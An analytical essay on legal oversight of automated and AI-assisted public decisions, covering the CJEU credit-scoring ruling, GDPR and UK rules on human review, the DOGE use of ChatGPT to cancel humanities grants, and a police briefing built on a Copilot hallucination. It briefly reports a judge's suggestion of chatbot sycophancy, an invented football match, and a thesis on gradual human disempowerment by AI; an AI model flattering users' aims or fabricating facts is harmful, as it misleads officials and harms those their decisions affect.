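The CJEU returned to credit scoring in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the Viennese court that heard her case, the information she received suggested she was creditworthy.

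An expert appointed by that court thought CK should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores the agency had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether it had treated her consistently.

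The CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, if the pass mark is 500 and an applicant scored 480, the agency could tell her that she would have scored 510 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

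Such an explanation is more useful to most people than a formula because it gives them something to dispute or change. Credit agencies have a reason besides trade secrecy to dislike giving it. Applicants who learn that a stable address raises their score may keep an old address on paper without becoming more likely to repay, which would make the address a weaker predictor of repayment.

Such an explanation is also harder to check than a formula. CK had already received a simple explanation that did not fit what had happened to her, and she could not have discovered this from the explanation alone. Even an honest account of how one fact affected the score would not reveal whether the agency had treated other people differently. The CJEU ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person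 may see. Someone independent can therefore check the explanation, but only if the person pursues the matter. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained itself properly to CK, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce that decision, and the CJEU did not rule until February 2025. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

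### When a human reviewer counts

CK relied on the right to an explanation of automated decisions. A company can therefore avoid both the prohibition and this duty to explain by showing that a person made the decision.

European data protection authorities advised in 2017 guidelines that a decision still falls under Article 22 if its human review is only a token one. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data.

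Some Uber drivers sued after the company deactivated their accounts for suspected fraud, and Uber replied that its employees had reviewed the findings. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown the employees' role to be much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not established what qualifications and knowledge they had. The burden of proof mattered because drivers cannot find out what a reviewer in another country did.

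In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million in a separate case, which began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine. The case shows that breaking Article 22 can be expensive, but it gives little guidance on how much human review is enough, because the authority found that the decisions were fully automated.

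California's new rules, which Rijo says will apply from 1 January 2027, set a more precise test. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

### The EU's rules in December 2026

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a November 2025 package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. The Commission wants to turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of the circumstances in which they are allowed. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for a bank to automate its loan decisions, even if it could easily employ a loan officer to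 make them.

None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and that position now goes into negotiations over the final text (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). On 23 November, the Commission and the other lawmakers were still working on the reforms (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). Article 22 therefore applies in its original form, as the CJEU has interpreted it.

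The EU's AI Act imposes oversight duties for high-risk uses of AI even if a person makes the final decision, whereas a meaningful human review takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. High-risk uses include credit scoring, decisions about public benefits, hiring, and many uses in policing and the courts. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

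They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments given final approval on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

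The Act also includes a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a significant decision, even if a human made it. This would help people whom Article 22 leaves out. But it depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, so people probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either.

When the oversight duties apply, telling reviewers about automation bias probably won't be enough. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, a warning reduced the errors people carried over from a biased AI but did not eliminate them.

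### The UK's different default

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. An organisation may now make a significant decision about someone solely by automated means if it provides certain safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

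The safeguards in Article 22C require the organisation to give the person information about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

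Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the Article 22C safeguards do not apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced it. Someone refused by software alone can therefore have stronger rights under the data protection rules than someone refused by an official who gave real thought to the case but relied heavily on the software. Other protections remain, such as any right to appeal the decision, and the public authority is still legally responsible for what its official decides.

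### What an official should know about the software

Huq argues that public law can help fill this gap, using a dispute about schools that the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in 1976. The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had planned to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with non-selective comprehensive schools. A newly elected council dropped the plan. It then had little time to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

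The minister lost. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew that teachers might refuse to help, but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection process without them.

Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation has a similar duty to inquire into the system as well as the case. The public authority should know whether the system is suitable for the task and how reliable it is, and should inquire further the more heavily it relies on the output. For example, if a benefits office assesses pensioners with software tested only on people of working age, an official could know every fact about a pensioner's claim but, without knowing how the software was tested, be unable to judge how much weight to give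 its recommendation.

Courts enforce this duty lightly. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court said that it is mainly up to the authority to decide what inquiries to make. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. This applies the *Wednesbury* standard, named after a 1947 case, under which judges overturn only decisions that no reasonable authority could have made. A council that had read the supplier's test report and asked a few questions would probably meet this standard, even if any statistician would have asked for more.

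Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, wants a more demanding duty when AI contributes significantly to a decision. According to Huq, Craig thinks the *Wednesbury* standard may not be enough. As an alternative, Craig suggests that courts review decisions more closely when AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt. If an authority relies substantially on a system, information about the system's reliability may become so central that deciding without that information is irrational.

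Huq's version is easier for a judge to adopt because it requires no new standard, and a judge should still be able to use it against an authority that made no inquiry. The two views differ most over an authority that made a half-hearted inquiry. An authority that has paid for a system has good reason not to look too hard for its faults, so a standard that lets the authority largely decide how far to inquire is too lenient. For decisions about someone's home or income, Craig's more searching review seems better suited.

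British judges have already required something similar under equality law. South Wales Police had used facial recognition without checking whether the software was less accurate for women or people from ethnic minorities. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held in *Bridges* that the force had a duty to investigate possible bias itself, even though the supplier treated details of its training data as confidential and an officer looked at each match before acting on it. The ruling makes it harder for a public authority to argue that the software's reliability is the supplier's responsibility. But it rests on a specific statutory duty to consider equality, so it does not establish that officials must check for every kind of error.

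A person can bring either kind of legal challenge only if they know that software was involved and can afford to go to court. Even if a challenge to the authority's inquiries succeeds, the authority usually only has to decide again, and it may reach the same result.

### Does a human reviewer protect anyone?

Data protection law and the AI Act both assume that a well-placed human can make an automated system safer. The American researcher Ben Green disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 policies from around the world that require human oversight. Green argued that people generally can't do what the policies ask. They tend to defer to a system when it is wrong, and when they override it they often make the decision worse, as most of the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did.

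If Green is right, a rule requiring human oversight can do harm. It lets an agency adopt a flawed or controversial system without defending it, by promising that a human will make the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that human, who may have known as little about why the system produced its result as the Dutch reviewers did.

There is stronger evidence that human oversight legitimises bad systems than that it shifts blame to the reviewers. UnitedHealth answered criticism of nH Predict by pointing out that medical directors make every adverse decision, which did not address whether the forecasts were fit for purpose. In the Dutch scandal, the official inquiries mainly blamed ministers, senior officials and institutions. But those inquiries followed years of public pressure, and an ordinary complaint about one decision may well go no further than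 the person who signed it.

Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would require them to show that it is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that their proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

Defenders of oversight can accept much of Green's evidence about accuracy and still want a person involved. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles for such a person. Besides correcting errors, a human can slow a system down, treat the person affected with dignity, or give reasons for the result. Slowness can limit the harm. Before Robodebt, Centrelink's staff investigated about 20,000 mismatched income records a year, and the automated scheme processed roughly that many each week. Staff could not have pursued so many doubtful debts by hand.

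A reviewer can also learn things that are not in the data. If the entries that OQ disputed were wrong, a bank employee with the time and authority to check her documents could have found the error, but a more accurate scoring formula would have repeated it. Much of the evidence against reviewers also comes from people who never learned whether they had been right. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who received feedback were much better at resisting an assistant that had been wrong.

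These are good reasons to keep a right to a human decision, which Green's proposal would not abolish, but they don't justify releasing an organisation from its other duties because a human was present. UK law does so by withdrawing the Article 22C safeguards, and the GDPR does so by treating a decision as outside Article 22 if a human meaningfully reviewed it. Someone whose reviewer was careful but mistaken needs an explanation and a chance to object as much as someone who had no reviewer.

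### Two minutes a case

In a hypothetical example, a council uses software to recommend who should receive an emergency housing payment. An official reviews 100 recommendations to refuse a payment, spends two minutes on each, and approves 98 of them. Each file has 15 pages, including a letter from the applicant.

The official who approved 98% of the software's refusals may still have checked each one. If the software was wrong in only two of the 100 cases, a perfect reviewer would also have approved 98. If it was wrong in 20, the official approved at least 18 wrongful refusals. To estimate how often the software was wrong, the council could ask experienced staff to decide 50 of the cases, chosen at random, without seeing the recommendations. If they would have paid ten of those applicants, about a fifth of the software's refusals were probably wrong.

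The two-minute review time is more damaging, because nobody can give 15 pages proper attention that quickly. The official probably did not follow the European guidelines' advice to consider all the relevant data. Speed would matter less if the refusals depended on a single fact, such as whether the applicant lived in the area. The two overrides suggest that the official had real authority to reject a recommendation, but the test requires more than authority.

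The consequences differ between the EU and the UK.

| If a court finds that the official's review was | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| A token | The refusals are unlawful unless an exception applies, most likely a law that authorises them and provides safeguards | The refusals can be lawful, but applicants are entitled to information, a hearing, human intervention and a way to contest them |
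| Meaningful | Article 22 does not apply, unless the recommendation itself counts as the decision | The Article 22C safeguards do not apply |

On these facts, the review looks like a token one under both systems. If the council used information about applicants' health, the UK's stricter rules would also apply.

Applicants in the EU have a second argument, that the recommendation was itself the decision because the official followed the software in almost all cases, much as banks followed SCHUFA. This argument is less certain to succeed. The CJEU was worried that when a score passed between two companies, neither would have to explain it, whereas a single council runs the software, employs the official and can be made to explain both. And a high rate of agreement proves reliance only if the official would have decided some cases differently without the recommendation, which the blind sample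 would also help to show.

The UK rules give the council an incentive to lengthen the reviews until they just count as meaningful, because it then no longer owes applicants the Article 22C safeguards, even though the official may still approve nearly everything. The duty to inquire would still apply. Huq's argument would give the applicants a reasonable case if the council had never asked how often the software was wrong about people like them. If the council had relied on the supplier's figures from another city, a court applying the ordinary standard might well accept that as enough, but one that followed Craig would examine it more closely.

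The council should also find out what the supplier does with the official's decisions. If the supplier retrains the software on them, the 98 recommendations the official approved will count as correct. The next version will learn to refuse similar people, and the supplier will be able to tell other councils that human reviewers agree with the software 98% of the time.

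## Chatbots in government decisions

The council's housing software was designed for that job and tested by its supplier, but officials can also put questions to a general-purpose chatbot. In 2025, US government efficiency staff used one to find reasons for cancelling research grants, and an English police force used evidence that a chatbot had made up about a football match.

### The humanities grants

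The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. Experts normally assess each application, a council advises, and the agency's chair makes the final decision. In early 2025, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut spending, began reviewing grants awarded under President Biden. The fullest account of what they did is a May ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026), based on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

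NEH staff had already rated the grants for involvement in diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the administration opposed. They marked some "N/A", or not applicable. Justin Fox of DOGE wanted to cancel some of those grants too, so he gave ChatGPT their descriptions with the same question each time: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no, include an explanation and stay under 120 characters. Fortune (2026) quotes a fuller version of the prompt, which also told ChatGPT to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

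ChatGPT received only the short description of each project in the agency's spreadsheet. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

The chatbot answered "yes" for a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, because they would shed light on Jewish thought. It gave the same answer for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. According to Fortune, it also answered "yes" for a North Carolina museum's request for $349,000 to replace its heating and air conditioning.

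The judge, Colleen McMahon, suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please the user, which would be sycophancy, but she made no finding that this happened. The words "relate at all" could explain many of the answers without sycophancy, since most projects about history or culture have some connection to a group of people.

### Who reviewed the answers and who signed

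Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the NEH staff's ratings in the final lists, which labelled each of ChatGPT's explanations a "DEI Rationale". He and a colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, then gave the lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair. They did not tell McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and he later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for the task.

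McDonald could still see that some rationales made no sense. On 1 April he emailed Fox that DOGE should let a project continue if its rationale showed no DEI component, but he added that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation.

DOGE staff wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an email address outside the agency. The letters did not mention ChatGPT or give a reason specific to any project. The version the court quotes says NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. Scholars who received the letters would have had no way of knowing that a chatbot had assessed their projects, and McDonald had no way of knowing either.

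It is less clear how many grants were cancelled because of ChatGPT. DOGE's cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 Biden-era grants survived, so a "no" from ChatGPT can't have saved many. McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate", so DOGE might have cancelled most of the grants anyway. But the court found that DOGE used the rationales to select grants, along with keyword searches, the DEI ratings and the fact that Biden's administration had awarded them.

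The government argued that McDonald had made the final decision. McMahon found that DOGE had made it, and that Congress had never given DOGE the power to do so. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, she also held that the cancellations discriminated by viewpoint, in violation of the First Amendment, and violated the right to equal protection. She ordered the government to rescind the cancellations. The government appealed in July 2026, and the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes the case as still before the appeals court.

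The finding that DOGE lacked authority would still apply if Fox had read every application himself. The ruling therefore gives governments little guidance on how an agency with that authority may use a chatbot.

### The match that never took place

Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group barred Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from their team's match against Aston Villa in the city on 6 November 2025. It acted on advice from West Midlands Police, which had classified the match as high-risk. The force's evidence included an earlier game between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The false claim was a hallucination by Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot.

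The IOPC (2026), which investigates police conduct in England and Wales, alleges that a staff member who researched the match took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. It also alleges that a senior officer who led work on the main briefing failed to ensure that it was accurate, and says the chief constable, Craig Guildford, may have failed to scrutinise it properly. The force presented that briefing to the Safety Advisory Group on 24 October.

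A police inspectorate review found eight inaccuracies, including the false match. The National (2026) reports that the force also overstated the number of Dutch police deployed at an earlier Maccabi match and claimed that Maccabi fans had intentionally targeted Muslim communities. The review traced the false match to Copilot, but press accounts do not link these other errors to AI. The ban may not have depended on the invented match.

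On 24 November, the Home Office (2025) wrote to Guildford about media coverage of the intelligence behind the ban, and noted that the force was carrying out a full debrief. Even so, Guildford told MPs "we don't use AI" and wrongly blamed a Google search, according to The Boar (2026), a student newspaper. In a letter of 12 January 2026, he admitted that the error came from Copilot. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that he apologised to the MPs for the erroneous evidence.

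The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that she had lost confidence in Guildford. Only the elected police and crime commissioner could dismiss him, as West Midlands News explains. Guildford retired on 16 January with immediate effect. In AP's *UK police chief who recommended ban of soccer fans of Israeli team*, he blamed a "political and media frenzy". He received £57,800 on leaving, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026).

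In August the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and the staff member. It has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer. Only Guildford is known to have left office, and he was under pressure over the ban itself and his wrong answers to MPs as well as the AI error.

### How a chatbot differs from a risk score

Kentucky's bail checklist had a stated purpose, 12 fixed questions and a cut-off of 14 points. Critics could argue that the cut-off was wrong, and researchers could compare the scores with what released defendants did. Fox's question also set a cut-off, with the words "at all", but nobody could say what scale it applied to.

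This also means that ChatGPT had no error rate for the task. To estimate one, DOGE could have asked two specialists to label 100 of the grants and compared their labels with ChatGPT's. But the specialists would first have needed a definition of DEI, and the error rate would have depended on how broad that definition was. When McDonald rejected a rationale, he could say that it made no sense to him, but he had no agreed standard to judge it by.

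DOGE also ran keyword searches. These were crude, but anyone, including a judge, could read the search terms and see what they selected. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, reports that the terms included "Tribal", "Immigrant" and "Gay", and that there were no similar searches for "white" or "heterosexual". A keyword search of the same text also returns the same grants every time, whereas a chatbot may answer the same question differently the second time.

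Copilot's error was to invent a past event. A risk score can be badly wrong about a defendant, but it does not invent a previous conviction. An invented event is easier to check than a forecast that a defendant will miss court, because it can be compared with existing records. Anyone with a list of West Ham's past matches could have found Copilot's mistake in a few minutes.

People who read a chatbot's output may not know that there is something to check. Judges in Kentucky knew when they were hearing a risk level, but a sentence from Copilot looks like any other once someone has pasted it into a briefing, and each person who passes the briefing on lends it some of their own authority. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes how machine outputs can gain authority through delegation and an organisation's rules, although the system does not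 understand its role as a person would. The Safety Advisory Group received the false match as police intelligence, which it had good reason to trust.

The grants case is better documented because Fox kept ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet, but the plaintiffs had to fight for the records. The Clearinghouse reports that the government first produced only 23 documents originating from NEH, leaving out a shared spreadsheet that was the review's central tool. In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to hand over DOGE's material as well. The duty to inquire into a system's reliability is of little use when an official, like McDonald, does not know that a system was used. Agencies would need a more basic rule requiring staff who use a chatbot's answer in a decision to keep the prompt, the answer and the model's name in the file.

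### When many officials ask the same model

Both cases involve one office and one chatbot. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) examine what happens when much of society consults similar models. They define AI delegation as adopting an AI's answer in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. Acting on a chatbot's answer without checking it may therefore count as delegation, but asking for background information does not.

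If many officials delegate to similar models, they tend to make the same mistakes in the same cases. This matters because public institutions rely on a second person to catch the first person's errors. Suppose a benefit claim goes to an official, then, if refused, to an internal reviewer and finally to a tribunal. Without AI, each wrongly refuses 20% of qualified applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only 0.8% of qualified applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) are then refused at all three stages.

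Now suppose all three consult a model that wrongly refuses only 10%.

| | Each person's error rate | Qualified applicants refused at all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the model | 20% | 0.8% |
| Each follows it in a random half of cases | 15% | 2.25% |
| Everyone always follows it | 10% | 10% |

When the officials who decide cases and those who hear appeals use the same model, each may become more accurate, but an applicant whom the model gets wrong can no longer rely on an appeal to correct the error. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan called this problem algorithmic monoculture in 2021 and showed that decision-makers who share an algorithm can be worse off overall even if it makes each of them individually more accurate.

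Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that how far this happens depends on how similar the models are and how differently people phrase their questions. Officials may also distrust the answers. DOGE's review was an extreme case because one person asked one chatbot the same question about every project. Any quirk in how the chatbot applied the term "DEI" could therefore affect hundreds of grants.

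The decisions can then become training data, because developers train new models on text that includes some of the letters, reports and rulings officials write. Researchers worry about model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose information about the original human writing. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping older data and filtering out AI-written text.

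Filtering AI-written text out of training data does not restore independent human judgement. Suppose a benefits official asks a chatbot whether an applicant's story is credible, accepts its answer, and writes the refusal in her own words. Even a perfect filter would keep the refusal, because a human wrote it, and the next model would learn from it as an example of human judgement. Paying people to produce new examples may not solve this either. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, people kept making a biased AI's errors after they stopped receiving its advice.

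Researchers have measured only parts of this loop. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite controlled studies in which generative AI improved individuals' stories or ideas but made them more alike across the group. Other studies found that words typical of chatbots have spread into academic papers and podcasts. Most research on whether people delegate decisions has asked about their intentions or their use of AI rather than observing what they did. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that nobody knows how common delegation is or has studied what happens when the more uniform output is fed back as training data.

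There is even less evidence that models learn from officials' decisions. Neither the grants case nor the police case shows that any model did. A police briefing kept in a force's own files would not reach a developer, but published rulings and council reports easily could.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their institutions through many small, sensible decisions to delegate to AI, without any AI system seizing power.

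States and companies serve people partly because people can vote, sue and shop elsewhere. They also need people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, which gives people influence beyond their formal rights. A government that treats its citizens badly risks strikes, lost revenue and officials who refuse to carry out orders.

If AI comes to do most of this work better and more cheaply, companies that keep their human staff will lose business to those that do not, and governments will face similar competition from other governments. Tax revenue would then come increasingly from firms that employ few people. The state could neglect its citizens with fewer consequences for itself, much as some oil-rich governments do when they can fund themselves from exports instead of taxes on wages. Firms that profit from AI could also use their wealth to influence laws and culture, which would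 make the change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to influence the institutions they depend on.

In the grants case, Cavanaugh testified that DOGE moved quickly to avoid "Government employees dragging their feet on cancellations". Reading more than a thousand applications would have required people who knew the field, and some of them might have objected or worked slowly. With ChatGPT, Fox could produce a reason for each cancellation without them.

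However, the power that NEH's staff lost went to two other people, not to the software. This is better evidence that AI can concentrate power among a few people than that humans in general are losing it. Kulveit and colleagues also predict that even those in charge will eventually have to cede power to AI or fall behind competitors who do. Neither case tests that prediction, which concerns a much more automated economy.

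### Courts, elections and budgets

The main objection is that officials remain bound by institutions that do not depend on people's usefulness as workers. A court overturned the grant cancellations because Congress had not given DOGE the power to make them, and Congress also controls the agency's budget. MPs could question Guildford, and an elected commissioner could have dismissed him. Governments also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, because pensioners vote. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when the state depends less on taxing its people.

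These are good reasons to doubt that neglect is inevitable. But pensioners and Norwegians live in societies that still need most adults to work, and no country has yet been free of that need. Their example shows that political rights can protect a group the economy doesn't need, but not that those rights would last if the group included almost everyone.

The checks also take effort and time. McMahon suspended the cancellations in July 2025 but did not order the agency to pay the grants, and her final ruling came 13 months after DOGE sent the letters. The scholars had organisations and lawyers to act for them. If courts, auditors and parliamentary staff came to rely on the same models as the agencies they oversee, they could still review decisions but miss the same errors as the agencies.

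### Could chatbots improve public decisions?

It is fair to compare AI advice with the decisions officials make without it, which are often poor. People devised the all-or-nothing repayments that ruined Dutch parents, and most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that AI advice can improve weak decisions, bring expertise to people who otherwise couldn't get it, and suggest options nobody had considered. For example, a small council with no statistician could ask a chatbot what is wrong with a supplier's test report.

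Correlation also has a benefit. People in the same circumstances can get different results depending on which official handles their case. A shared model could treat them more consistently, which is an improvement as long as its errors are rare and someone independent can correct them.

Newer models may make up fewer events, such as football matches that never took place. But Fox had not decided what he was asking, so even a perfect model could not have given him a useful answer. More use of AI might have helped West Midlands Police if an officer had used a chatbot to list every factual claim in the briefing and then checked each against its source. It is also easier to keep the benefits of shared advice if the people who hear appeals reach their own view before they see the model's recommendation. In the hypothetical example, a tribunal that did so would cut the share of qualified applicants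 refused at all three stages from 10% to 2%, even if the first two officials always followed the model.
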